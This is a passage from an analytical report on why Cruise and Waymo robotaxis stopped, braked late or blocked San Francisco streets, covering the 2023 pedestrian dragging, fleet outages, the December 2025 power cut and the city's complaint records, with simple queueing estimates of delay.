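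Reporters disagreed about why placing a cone on the bonnet stopped the cars. Mission Local (2023) said that the cars treat cones as sure signs of an emergency. Futurism, citing the technology site Motherboard, suggested that the cone blocked the lidar on the roof. Neither explanation came with evidence from the companies. The lidar explanation is weakened by the fact that a cone on the bonnet would hide only part of a roof sensor's view, though hiding the area directly ahead might be enough. A third possibility is that the car detects the contact and responds as it would to a minor crash. Cruise similarly blamed part of the North Beach stoppage that August on a pedestrian who had deliberately touched a car.

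On any of these accounts, it would be odd to call the stop a false positive, because there was a cone on the bonnet, where no cone should be. The software did not identify the cone as a prank or determine that the road was clear. A human driver would have got out and moved the cone, which a robotaxi cannot do. There is a good argument for designing a robotaxi to stay still when something unexplained is on its bonnet, since it might be a person.

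Raman's figures covered the first days of the protests, so the retrievals she blamed on interference by the public may include some coned cars, but she did not say how many.

### The bus that the software expected to keep moving

After the Geary Boulevard crash, the next prediction error that Cruise admitted made a car brake too late. On 23 March 2023, an articulated city bus (two sections joined by a flexible connection) pulled out from a stop in front of a Cruise robotaxi and slowed to a halt. The robotaxi hit the back of the bus at about 10 miles an hour, but nobody was injured. In Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, chief executive Kyle Vogt called the damage to the robotaxi minor, while Claims Journal (2023) called it moderate.

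Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), dated 3 April, lists three conditions for the error. First, the software had to see both sections of the vehicle. The vehicle then had to move so that its rear section completely hid the front. Finally, the vehicle had to slow down close to the robotaxi within a few seconds of the front disappearing.

On 23 March, the software kept estimating the motion of the bus's front section, which was hidden from view. It calculated that the front was still moving with traffic and predicted that the rear would follow, as it normally does. But the rear section was in plain view and slowing down. According to Vogt, the car reacted to what it predicted the front of the bus would do instead of what the back was actually doing.

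Cummings gives a different account. She writes that Cruise blamed a model that had estimated where the back of the bus would be from the dimensions of a normal bus, and that the model rejected lidar data that had located it correctly. That would be a perception error, whereas Cruise's notice describes a prediction error. The notice deserves more weight here because it is the company's formal statement to its regulator and explains the mechanism in detail. In both accounts, the software relied on its model of the bus more than on its sensor data.

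The faulty code had been in use in San Francisco for ten weeks before the crash, since a software release on 12 January. Cruise's cars passed similar buses every day without hitting any. Vogt wrote that they had driven more than a million driverless miles without another collision of this type, and that the crash rarely recurred in simulation even under very similar conditions. Engineers could have tested the cars behind hundreds of buses and missed the fault, unless the front half of one of those buses was hidden from the car and the bus then braked. Cruise updated every car within two days of the crash and recalled 300 units of the software.

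### The dragging of 2 October 2023

The best-documented error in Cruise's history involved a car that moved off when it should have stayed still. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause and published the analysis, with many passages blacked out, in a filing to state regulators (Cruise, 2024). Exponent relied on Cruise to supply the car's recorded data. The safety researcher Philip Koopman pieced the timings together in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) and drew harsher conclusions from them. He recommends assuming that the published material shows Cruise in the most favourable light possible.

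At about 9:30 p.m., an empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light at Market Street, in the lane nearest the kerb. A Nissan with a human driver was in the lane to its left. The lights turned green and both cars moved off. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal, and began walking from right to left across their lanes.

Before the first collision, the robotaxi had been tracking the woman for about half a minute, correctly labelled as a pedestrian. It also correctly predicted that she would be out of its lane by the time it arrived. But during the 2.6 seconds she spent crossing that lane, it sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour. Koopman argues that speeding up was inconsistent with California's rule that drivers must slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and that it used up time the car would soon need.

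The woman stopped in the Nissan's lane, apparently because oncoming traffic was blocking her way. By 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, its software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them. The software checked whether either of them would cross the robotaxi's own path, but did not account for what would happen if they hit each other. The Nissan struck her at nearly 22 miles an hour, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, and the Nissan's driver later fled.

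Cruise staff afterwards called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". Koopman thinks it is quite foreseeable that a car will sometimes knock a pedestrian into the next lane. The software's forecasts support his view, since they had nearly predicted the first half of the scenario.

The Nissan carried the woman on its bonnet before she tumbled over its roof. A person in that position looks very little like someone walking, and the robotaxi's tracking of her became intermittent within a second of the first impact. She landed face down in the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The robotaxi was then travelling at 18.4 miles an hour and still gently accelerating.

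The car last correctly classified the woman as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before contact. It braked in response to a cruder signal, the detection of "occupied space" ahead. The software sent braking and steering commands a quarter of a second before contact, which slowed the car by only half a mile an hour. It hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, and its left front wheel ran over her.

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided touching her if it had requested full braking at the moment she landed, rather than half a second later. Koopman accepts that some delay may be necessary to limit phantom braking, but says even a slightly quicker response would probably have reduced her injuries.

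The car mistook running a woman over for a side impact. Its collision detection system registered the impact correctly, then used the object tracks from just before contact to work out which part of the car had been hit. At that point the woman was so close to the front of the car that the bodywork hid most of her from the lidar. Only one raised leg was in view, bent up and out towards the next lane. The track did not match her real position, and the system placed her at the side of the car.

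Cruise had programmed its cars to make an emergency stop and stay where they were after a frontal collision with a person. After a side impact, they would make a milder "outermost lane stop", pulling over out of traffic. The robotaxi used the side-impact response, so it braked to a standstill, paused for about a twentieth of a second and set off again with the woman underneath.

Even with the wrong response, the car should not have needed to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But Cruise's stored map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software didn't accept the spot as a valid place to stop.

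The car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 miles an hour. Her feet and lower legs were visible to its left side camera the whole time, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them. Her body resisted the car's motion, which made a wheel spin and set off the traction control. A growing mismatch between the left rear wheel and the others then put the car into a degraded state, Cruise's term for driving with a known fault, and it stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact. The software had diagnosed a wheel problem without identifying that anyone was trapped. Koopman notes that without that diagnosis, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

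Remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman's main recommendation is therefore that after any collision that may have involved a person, the car should wait for a human to look before it moves, even if it blocks the lane.

Exponent found that the root cause of the second movement was the car's wrong judgement that the collision had come from the side. The inaccurate track and the map error contributed. The car's failure to keep classifying the woman as a pedestrian did not affect its response after the collision, because Cruise's software treated anything it hit as a possible person unless it was a vehicle or other large object. The car would still have pulled over if it had classified her correctly throughout but misjudged her position.

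The failure also went beyond perception. The forecasting software could not represent a crash between two other road users, and the response rules let a car drive on after hitting a possible person based on one uncertain estimate. Better perception might have interrupted the sequence of events at several points, but a rule to stay stopped would have prevented the dragging even with the same sensors and mistakes. Cruise's cars would stay stopped with a traffic cone on the bonnet, and remote staff saw the woman on the bonnet before she fell under the wheel.

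Exponent and Koopman differ most over the first impact. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it. Drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and would have needed at least another 1.1 seconds to stop, so even a quick driver who reacted to the Nissan's collision would have been about a fifth of a second too late. Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard, excusing the robotaxi for accelerating towards the crosswalk because its forecasts were so good, then for missing the Nissan's collision because nobody could have expected it, and then for braking late because a human would have been slower still. His objection is fair, since a computer does not need two seconds to notice a collision in the next lane. They agree about what happened afterwards. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have known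 there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

Cruise admitted the car's wrong judgement in its recall notice of 2 November, also titled *Equipment Recall Report* (2023). Recall 23E-086 covered 950 units of the software, and Cruise said that the car would have remained stationary with the update. It estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over 3 million autonomous miles in the city by August, according to KQED. The chance of at least one such collision in 3 million miles is about 26 percent at the higher rate and about 3 percent at the lower rate. The crash therefore fits the higher rate better, though one event can't rule out the lower one.

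NHTSA had opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, and closed it in January 2025 on the basis of this recall. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) quotes Cruise's description of the fault and offers no reconstruction of its own. It also reports that Cruise identified 1,113 conflicts with pedestrians, of which five ended in a collision and three in an injury. So the account of the most thoroughly investigated crash in this group still relies on Cruise's data and an analysis Cruise paid for.

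### How many stops have a known cause?

Some stops have simpler causes that better object recognition would not fix. In February 2023, a Waymo car stopped in a San Francisco street and held up the traffic behind it because someone had not completely closed a back door, according to a photo caption in IEEE Spectrum.

Other stops remain unexplained. In September 2022, a Cruise car named Peaches stopped in the middle of a street with an Associated Press reporter on board, who got out and walked the remaining blocks. WHYY's *No one is driving this taxi. What possibly could go wrong?* recounts that when the reporter later raised the stop with Vogt, Vogt apologised and gave an assurance that Cruise had fixed the problem. The article does not describe the problem.

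Nine of these cases involve cars stopping or getting stuck, counting the cone protests as one case and leaving out the cars that braked too late or moved when they shouldn't have. Only two have a clear published cause, the wrong prediction on Geary Boulevard and the Waymo door. For the crashes at Mission Street and Stanyan Street, Cruise identified what the car was reacting to but not what, if anything, the software got wrong. None of the nine has misclassification as a confirmed cause. The 2024 braking recall doesn't show which part of the software was at fault, because the remedy Cruise described changed perception, prediction and planning together.

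The reconstructed cases are a tiny share of the reported incidents. By 16 August 2023, the City and County of San Francisco had processed reports of 431 incidents involving driverless Cruise cars, most of them unexpected stops. The reconstructed cases are also unusual, because Cruise investigated and published the errors that led to crashes, and a car that brakes in front of real traffic is much more likely to crash than one that stops for a shadow on an empty street. Misperception could therefore be common among the unexplained stops without appearing in the reconstructed cases.

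The table includes the three crashes in which the error did not produce a needless stop.

| Case | What the car did | Where the error lay | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geary Boulevard, June 2022 | Braked partway through a left turn | Prediction | Company admission; police finding on fault only |
| Associated Press ride, September 2022 | Halted in mid-street | Unknown | Passenger's account |
| Waymo car, February 2023 | Halted in the street | Other: unclosed door | Magazine caption |
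| Articulated bus, March 2023 | Braked too late | Prediction | Company admission |
| Cone protests, July 2023 | Stayed put with a cone on the bonnet | Other: deliberate interference | Reporters' conflicting explanations |
| Fourth and Bryant, August 2023 | Stopped at construction cones | Unknown | City's inference from a bystander's post |
| Turning lorry, August 2023 | Stopped beside a moving lorry | Prediction or planning, unconfirmed | Company account of the events |
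| Wet concrete, August 2023 | Drove into a construction site and got stuck | Unknown | News report |
| Fire truck, August 2023 | Braked too late | Perception and prediction | Company account |
| 26th and Mission, August 2023 | Stopped as a speeding car approached | Planning suspected | Company account; outsider's reading of video |
| Pedestrian dragging, October 2023 | Pulled over with a person underneath | Perception of position, with prediction, map and planning errors | Company admission and commissioned analysis |
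| Filbert Street, October 2023 | Braked hard in another car's path | Planning suspected | Passenger's guess |

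## When many cars stop at once

Most of the single-car stops have no published cause. The companies have explained more about why many of their cars stopped together, partly because officials kept asking. In the three best-documented events, many cars needed help at about the same time and the company couldn't give it quickly enough.

### Gough Street, June 2022

On the night of 28 June 2022, nearly 60 Cruise cars stopped across San Francisco over a 90-minute period after losing contact with a company server. The figure comes from internal messages described in WIRED's *Cruise's Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022). The best-known jam was on Gough Street, a major one-way road. The City and County of San Francisco counted 13 Cruise cars blocking several lanes there and wrote that removing them by hand took hours. An eyewitness cited in the AI Incident Database's *Incident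 253* reported up to 20 cars.

Cruise cars also boxed in a driver named Calvin Hu near Golden Gate Park that night. Two stopped in front of him and one beside him, then more stopped behind, trapping a paratransit bus as well. He got out by driving over the kerb of the central reservation.

Six weeks earlier, on 18 May, Cruise had lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes. Staff could not see where the cars were, talk to the riders or use the tool for moving stopped cars to the side of the road. A Cruise spokesperson told WIRED that the cars had been able to move over using their fallback systems. That month, an anonymous employee wrote to the California Public Utilities Commission that Cruise lost contact with its cars "with regularity".

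The Drive reported that Cruise publicly attributed the June jam to "an issue" that had made some vehicles "cluster together", without identifying the issue.

A car can keep driving after it loses its connection. Cruise later told federal regulators that its planned Origin would keep driving by itself for a set time after an outage, unless it needed a customer support or remote assistance call. If the existing cars worked the same way, an outage would strand any car that needed help before the connection came back.

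### North Beach, August 2023

Ten Cruise cars stopped in the narrow streets of North Beach on Friday 11 August 2023. A photo caption in the city's letter to federal regulators gives the date as 10 August, but the letter's main text gives 11 August. InsideEVs' *Cruise AV Robotaxis Block SF Street, Connectivity Issues Blamed* also places the stoppage on the day after the state voted on 10 August to expand Cruise's service.

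Cruise first blamed a music festival in Golden Gate Park, more than four miles away. According to Fortune (2023), the company said the festival "posed wireless bandwidth constraints" that delayed its connection to the cars.

On 16 August Cruise gave a different explanation, reported in KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023). It said a pedestrian had deliberately touched one of the cars, which stopped and waited for a remote adviser. More pedestrians then touched the car, prolonging the stop, and other Cruise cars that were picking up or dropping off riders queued behind it. Cruise said the cars were moving again after about 15 minutes. It now attributed to the network a separate set of stoppages near the festival, where field staff had to move several cars because of slow data and dense crowds.

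City officials doubted the new account. The cars had stopped on both Grant Avenue and Vallejo Street, and the officials could not see from the videos how someone touching one car would have blocked both streets. An unconfirmed possibility is that a queue extended around the corner where the two streets cross.

Aaron Peskin, a city supervisor, told KTVU that whatever had disabled the cars, remote staff could not communicate with them in time to move them. The touch may explain why the first car stopped, but not why nobody could move it for 15 minutes when there had been no real crash.

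### How often did several cars stop together?

North Beach was unusual mainly for its size. The City and County of San Francisco listed other incidents involving more than one Cruise car since its previous letter in September 2022:

| Cars involved | Incidents | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | September 2022 to June 2023 |
| 3 | 3 | November 2022 to May 2023 |
| 4 | 2 | February and March 2023 |
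| 5 | 3 | December 2022 to June 2023 |
| 6 | 1 | January 2023 |
| 8 or more | 2 | 11 and 12 May 2023 |

The letter's text gives the total as 21, but the rows add up to 28, and the letter does not explain the difference. Either total averages two or three incidents a month. The city relied on complaints to count them and believed that many more went unreported.

The table does not list causes. Most of the incidents involved only two cars, and the second may have stopped behind the first. The two largest incidents are harder to explain that way. They happened seven weeks after GM and Cruise told federal regulators that technical and operational improvements had prevented any clustering "of a similar scale" since June 2022.

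### The power cut of December 2025

The city's 2023 letter also warned about power cuts. Earlier that August, a Cruise car had reportedly blocked a junction for about 30 minutes after a fire knocked out the traffic signal. City officials asked what would happen if hundreds or thousands of cars did the same in an emergency. They found out after Cruise had closed its service, and the cars involved were Waymo's.

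On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests for confirmation arrived at once that a backlog built up, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers.

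In January, Waymo refused to tell a state hearing how many stoppages there had been, claiming that the number was a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded the company, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo later told regulators that there had been 1,593. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reported that these were stops of at least two minutes. Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so there were about two long stops per car. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) apparently mistook stops for cars in a summary that refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

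The cars had roughly one long stop for every four or five dark signals they crossed successfully. The comparison is crude, because some cars may have been stuck in ordinary gridlock, but it suggests long waits were common.

Staff or emergency crews had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times to report stopped cars, and one city employee spent 53 minutes on hold.

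Waymo's explanations for the delayed confirmations differ slightly. Two days after the power cut, a spokesperson blamed the scale of the outage and "its impact on local connectivity", according to Lightsource. The company's blog post the next day mentioned the number of requests but not connectivity. It is unclear how much of the delay came from weak phone networks and how much from too few staff.

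Waymo's management made the problem worse by not immediately pausing the service. Its staff told a city hearing in March 2026 that they had wanted riders to reach their destinations. The power company's estimates of when power would return were also too optimistic. Fortune (2025) reports that Koopman called the episode a failure of operational management, not of software. That seems mostly right, although the software contributed by sending so many requests.

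### Sixty cars and five advisers

A shortage of advisers can quickly block streets. Suppose 60 cars request help at the same moment, five advisers are on duty, and each car takes three minutes. The advisers clear five cars every three minutes, so they release the last five after 36 minutes. The average car is stationary for 19.5 minutes, including its three minutes of help.

The table shows what happens when one thing changes at a time.

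| Situation | Average car released | Last car released |
|---|---|---|
| 60 cars, 5 advisers, 3 minutes each | 19.5 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 10 advisers | 10.5 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Half the cars no longer need help | 10.5 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Slow data doubles the time per car | 39 minutes | 72 minutes |
| No connection for the first 20 minutes | 39.5 minutes | 56 minutes |

*The averages cover only the cars that need help.*

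The example treats the cars as independent, but on a street they block each other. A car that gets its answer at minute 3 still cannot move if the robotaxi in front waits until minute 36. Suppose five of the 60 cars are lined up in one lane and the advisers answer requests in random order. The car at the back can leave only when all five have their answers, which takes about 32 minutes on average.

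Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in images of the December power cut. He wrote for Stanford CIS that staff might have to free particular cars first, and that this could be difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately. Answering requests from the car at the front of each line first would help a lot and would not require extra advisers.

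The December problem also lasted for hours, because a car that got past one dark signal soon reached another and might need help again. For example, five advisers who spend three minutes on each car can handle 100 requests an hour. If the cars send 120, the backlog grows by 20 every hour until requests slow down or more staff arrive. This fits the account of Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, who told the March hearing that the cars had coped at first and that the trouble came as the outage continued into the evening.

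### How often do the cars need help?

After the New York Times reported that staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles, Cruise's Vogt wrote in November 2023 that the cars were getting remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time, according to Gizmodo. A spokesperson said that a session typically began every four to five miles. Vogt added that many sessions ended before a person had looked, because the car had resolved the problem itself, according to Teslarati.

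At an average of 12 miles an hour, a car takes 20 to 25 minutes to cover four to five miles. Sessions took up 2 to 4 percent of that time, so each lasted roughly 24 seconds to a minute. Such a car would send about one request during a 20-minute outage like the one in May 2022. Some of those requests would resolve themselves, but the rest could leave a good part of the fleet stuck.

Cruise had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. If a person was involved for the whole of each session, an assistant with 15 cars that each needed help 2 percent of the time would be busy for 30 percent of a shift, and one with 20 cars at 4 percent would be busy for 80 percent. That staffing is enough for a normal evening, but at 80 percent a small rise in requests would create a queue.

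Waymo has fewer remote staff per car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026. The fleet had 3,000 vehicles and drove over four million miles a week, so there was one agent for about 43 vehicles, or for roughly 340 miles of driving every hour. If Waymo's cars sent requests as often as Cruise's had, each agent would receive one about every 50 seconds.

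The true rate is not public. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward Markey's office, states that he asked seven companies how often remote staff helped their vehicles and all seven refused to disclose it. Waymo told him in a letter that requests per mile had fallen over time, that the average reply took "a matter of seconds", and that its cars resolved the vast majority of requests before an agent answered. Even if all of this is true, Waymo could still be very vulnerable to a power cut, because averages over millions of ordinary miles reveal little about an evening when hundreds of cars need help at once.

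If Waymo also had 70 agents on duty in December, all of them free, one request from each of the 800 cars would have meant 11 or 12 requests per agent, almost the same load as in the queue example. At 20 seconds per answer, the agents would have answered them all in about four minutes. The long waits therefore suggest that cars sent repeated requests, that answers took much longer than usual, or that many agents were busy elsewhere.

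Markey's report puts more weight on latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the agent. Waymo's median one-way latency was about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines. The extra tenth of a second makes little difference when a stationary car has been queuing for ten minutes, but it could matter more if a car is acting on an agent's outdated view of a changing junction.

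### Fixing the queue

Waymo's main fix was to have its cars send fewer requests, rather than to hire more agents. Jain told the March hearing that the company could now notify its whole fleet of a regional power cut, so that cars reaching a dark signal "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", Wang reported. Waymo also said it had trained more hotline staff and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first. Its representatives would not tell the supervisors when it would have more capacity, according to SFCTA.

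Cutting requests makes sense. Waymo introduced the checks early in its deployment out of "an abundance of caution", when a reply took seconds and the wait did little harm. When a reply takes many minutes, a waiting car can block a junction, so a car should need a better reason to request a check. The new update makes this adjustment for power cuts, but cars that received the current queue length could make it in any emergency.

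The drawback is that nobody now checks the car's decision, which matters more if agents often corrected it before. Markey asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's driving plan, but Waymo's answer didn't include a figure.

The fix was also narrow, because instructions about dark signals don't help a car stuck in traffic with a flat battery. After the Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, then asked the state for tougher standards during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

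### Where perception comes in

None of the three main events involved a confirmed perception error. The Gough Street cars had lost their connection to the server. In North Beach, if Cruise's second account is right, the first car detected real contact but misinterpreted it as a crash. In December, Waymo's cars generally recognised that the signals were dark, since they treated them as four-way stops.

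Uncertainty seems to have prompted many of the cars' requests to remote staff in December, but a request does not show that the car had misperceived anything. Waymo wrote to Markey that its cars contact remote staff in ambiguous situations "even if the ADS can confidently proceed". Some of the cars that blocked junctions in December may therefore have been waiting for permission to do something they could already do safely.

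How long a street stays blocked depends mostly on whether the connection works and how many people are answering requests. A car that needs help with something trivial can block a lane for half an hour if it is last in the queue. Better perception would still help, because halving the number of requests shortens the queue as much as doubling the staff.

Perception may have mattered more on 18 November 2026, when Waymo paused its San Francisco service because several cars had jammed traffic on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A car's cameras and lidar can detect standing water without showing how deep it is. A remote agent looking through the same cameras may not be able to tell either, so even an immediate answer from the agent might not get the car moving.

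## What the city's complaint records show about blocked streets

Most reported stops involved one car on one street, rather than the outages that made headlines. San Francisco's government kept the fullest public count of these stops, using complaints because the companies did not disclose how often their cars stopped.

### How the city counted

In late May 2022, managers in the city's emergency department began to notice 911 calls about driverless cars blocking traffic lanes, according to SFMTA. Callers described cars that signalled one way while moving the other, and drivers who had to mount the pavement to get past. City staff also collected incidents from social media, and after September 2022 they began tracking reports from bus and train operators, firefighters and street maintenance crews. SFMTA removed duplicates, since several people might report the same car.

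Many of the city workers best placed to see the cars filed few reports. The City and County of San Francisco gives the examples of school crossing guards, parking control officers and many police officers, who would have had to stop directing traffic to write one.

The city also changed what it counted. At first it counted only cars that had stopped in a travel lane, but by August 2023 it was counting "street interference incidents", which include driving errors such as failing to give way. The earlier and later totals are therefore not directly comparable.

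| Total | Period | Companies | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | Up to September 2022 | Cruise | Stops in travel lanes: 28 from 911 calls, 20 from social media |
| 92 | 29 May to 31 December 2022 | All, mostly Cruise | Unplanned stops |
| 431 | Up to 16 August 2023 | Cruise, driverless cars only | Stops and driving errors |
| Almost 600 | Up to 7 August 2023 | All, including unidentified cars | Stops and driving errors |

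The last total comes from *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, slides that Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023) presented to state regulators. They wrote that "SF doesn't know" how many unexpected stops there had really been.

The city's incident counts changed even after the period they covered had ended. By May 2023 the city had recorded 101 Cruise incidents for June to December 2022, more than its earlier total for all companies over almost the same months. Late reports or the wider definition could explain the increase.

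### Where and when the cars stopped

The large majority of the Cruise incidents were unexpected stops. Where the city knew the location, over a quarter were in intersections or crosswalks, and more than half were on the bicycle network. More than 75 percent were on streets with public transport. (Another passage in the same letter puts the transit share at just over 70 percent, perhaps because it covers a different period.)

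More than 60 percent of the complaints were about streets in the city's High Injury Network, the 12 percent of street miles with 68 percent of severe and fatal injuries. Those streets therefore had about 11 times as many complaints per mile as other streets. Busy streets have more robotaxis, more crashes and more people to complain, so complaints and injuries would cluster in the same places even if the cars stopped at random. The pattern therefore doesn't show that dangerous streets were harder for the cars to drive on.

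The concentration still matters, because a needless stop does more harm on a busy street than on a quiet one.

Most of the incidents happened at night. *San Francisco's Comments on the Draft Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise* (City and County of San Francisco, 2023) gives times for 231 Cruise incidents, of which 81 percent happened between 7 p.m. and 7 a.m. and only 12 percent during the morning and evening peaks. The city could not tell whether the cars had more trouble in the dark, had more trouble when carrying paying passengers, or drove more at night.

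### Buses and trains

A bus often can't steer round a stopped car, and a train never can. SFMTA's protest letter of January 2023 describes three delays in detail, all from the same nine days:

- On 22 September 2022, a Cruise car held up a bus on O'Farrell Street for about 21 minutes, with 19 riders affected. SFMTA took the bus out of service afterwards, so people further along the route lost it too.
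- On 23 September, five Cruise cars stopped on Mission Street. Two were in the bus lane, two were in the next lane and one was across the centre line. A bus with no way past lost at least 13 minutes, and the stoppage affected 45 riders.
- On 30 September, a Cruise car nearly collided with a light rail train at Carl and Cole Streets, then sat across both tracks for about 7 minutes. The train had about 140 people on board.

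If every rider was delayed for the full length of the stop, the total delays were 399, 585 and 980 rider-minutes. The shortest stop caused the largest total delay because it blocked a full train. SFMTA thought a human driver who made the same mistake would probably have backed up and let the train through. Cruise later told the city that it had fixed the problem behind the near miss, but its cars stopped on light rail tracks again in early 2023. In its letter, SFMTA cited at least three later blockages of rail cars, lasting 9 to 18 minutes.

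SFMTA also estimated that at rush hour the same stops could have delayed roughly 6,000 riders on Mission Street, 3,000 on O'Farrell Street and 2,700 at Carl and Cole. Each figure is about a tenth of the daily ridership of the lines involved, so SFMTA seems to have used a rule of thumb rather than a traffic model. The stops would surely have delayed more riders at rush hour, but I wouldn't rely on these numbers.

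In 2023, transit operators reported about two incidents a month involving Cruise cars. That was a small part of the total, which reached nearly 60 a month by spring, but the city pointed out that Cruise's paid service had been running when few buses were out.

### Drivers, cyclists and pedestrians

A stopped robotaxi can cause a crash between other cars. On 10 March 2023, two private cars collided near Shrader and Oak Streets while trying to pass a disabled Cruise car. Four days later, a caller reported three Cruise cars blocking a driveway on 14th Street.

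Waymo's cars also blocked traffic. The City and County of San Francisco's *San Francisco Comments on the Draft Resolution Approving Authorization for Waymo* (2023) describes a Waymo car that blocked Castro Street on 18 April while it picked up a passenger. Several drivers crossed the double yellow line to get round it, and someone parked at the kerb could not pull out. The car had presumably chosen to stop there and was not malfunctioning, but the drivers behind it had to take the same risk as if it had broken down.

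SFMTA warned that drivers swerving around a stopped car might enter a bike lane or crosswalk. It also warned that a robotaxi stopped in a bike lane forces cyclists to wait or merge into traffic, where another vehicle could hit them. The robotaxi company's collision data would not include such a crash, because the robotaxi would not have touched anyone. The warnings are reasonable, but the letter gives no example of a cyclist or pedestrian injured in this way.

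### How much delay can one car cause?

In the summer of 2023, a Cruise car carrying an NBC reporter stopped diagonally across two lanes of 19th Avenue for 20 minutes. The road carries over 100,000 vehicles a day. The city did not estimate the delay, but we can estimate it roughly with a simple queueing model.

Suppose 1,000 vehicles an hour arrive at a street where a stopped robotaxi leaves room for only 700 an hour to pass. The queue grows by 300 vehicles an hour and reaches 100 after 20 minutes. If the robotaxi then leaves, 1,600 vehicles an hour can pass while 1,000 an hour still arrive, so the queue shrinks by 600 an hour and clears in another 10 minutes.

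Over those 30 minutes the queue averages 50 vehicles, so the total delay is 50 × 0.5 hours, or 25 vehicle-hours. About 500 vehicles arrive during that time, and each is delayed three minutes on average. The longest delay is six minutes, for a driver who arrives 14 minutes after the robotaxi stops.

The result is very sensitive to how long the car stays and how busy the street is.

| Situation | Longest queue | Time to clear afterwards | Total delay |
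|---|---|---|---|
| 20-minute stop, 1,000 vehicles an hour | 100 | 10 minutes | 25 vehicle-hours |
| 10-minute stop | 50 | 5 minutes | about 6 vehicle-hours |
| 40-minute stop | 200 | 20 minutes | 100 vehicle-hours |
| 20-minute stop, 1,300 vehicles an hour | 200 | 40 minutes | 100 vehicle-hours |
| 20-minute stop, 600 vehicles an hour | None | None | None |

Doubling the length of a stop quadruples the total delay, because the queue is twice as long and lasts twice as long. Waymo told the August 2023 hearing that it took about 10 minutes on average to retrieve a car, compared with Cruise's 14. On this street, a 14-minute stop would cause about 12 vehicle-hours of delay, roughly twice as much as a 10-minute one.

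The bottom row helps explain why the city was so worried about daytime service. At night, 600 vehicles an hour can get past a stopped car without queuing, but the same stop on the same street at rush hour could cause 100 vehicle-hours of delay. Most of the complaints came from hours when a blocked lane did relatively little harm to general traffic. The example counts a bus carrying 45 people as one vehicle, so it understates the harm on a transit street.

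### Were the cars getting worse?

Complaints about Cruise averaged about 14 a month in the last seven months of 2022 and 38 a month in the first four months of 2023. Julia Friedlander, SFMTA's senior manager for automated driving policy, told the August hearing that "things are not getting better". But the fleet was also driving much more, and the city did not publish a rate of complaints per mile. Cruise had redacted its mileage from its public filings.

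The available mileage figures allow a rough estimate of how far Cruise's cars drove per complaint. Between June and November 2022 the city recorded 74 Cruise incidents. For the same months, Cruise reported about 373,000 driverless test miles to the DMV and about 53,000 miles to the CPUC, which may partly overlap. That is one complaint for every 5,000 to 5,800 miles. From January to mid-August 2023 the city added about 324 incidents. Cruise's driverless cars had covered almost 2.1 million miles by 18 July, which gives more than 6,000 miles per complaint even without the mileage from the final weeks.

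Complaints per mile seem to have stayed about the same or fallen slightly, and most of the rise in the monthly totals came from extra driving. The city had also widened its definition and begun collecting reports from its own staff, which should have pushed the rate up, so Cruise's cars may have been improving. Residents still had to deal with the total number of blocked streets.

The monthly figures give another reason not to treat complaint counts as a measure of software quality. Between February and March 2023, complaints about Cruise rose from 19 to 59, and complaints about Waymo rose from 10 to 34. A fault in one company's software can't explain why both more than tripled in the same month. Storms, growing fleets and people becoming more willing to complain are better explanations.

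### How many stops went unreported?

The city believed it heard about only a small fraction of incidents. For an incident to be reported, someone has to see the stopped car, know whom to call and think it is worth the trouble, and few people are out at 2 a.m. Callers also struggled to tell a Cruise car from a Waymo car, so some entries do not list a company.

The power cut of December 2025 suggests that complaints could easily miss most stops. The city called Waymo's hotline 31 times that day, about once for every 51 long stops that Waymo later disclosed. That ratio shouldn't be applied to the 2023 complaints, because one call may have covered several cars and dispatchers were also handling a citywide emergency.

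### Why the counts can't settle the cause

The city sorted incidents by what the car did and where, so incidents caused by a falsely detected obstacle, a faulty door or a lost connection could all be in the same category.

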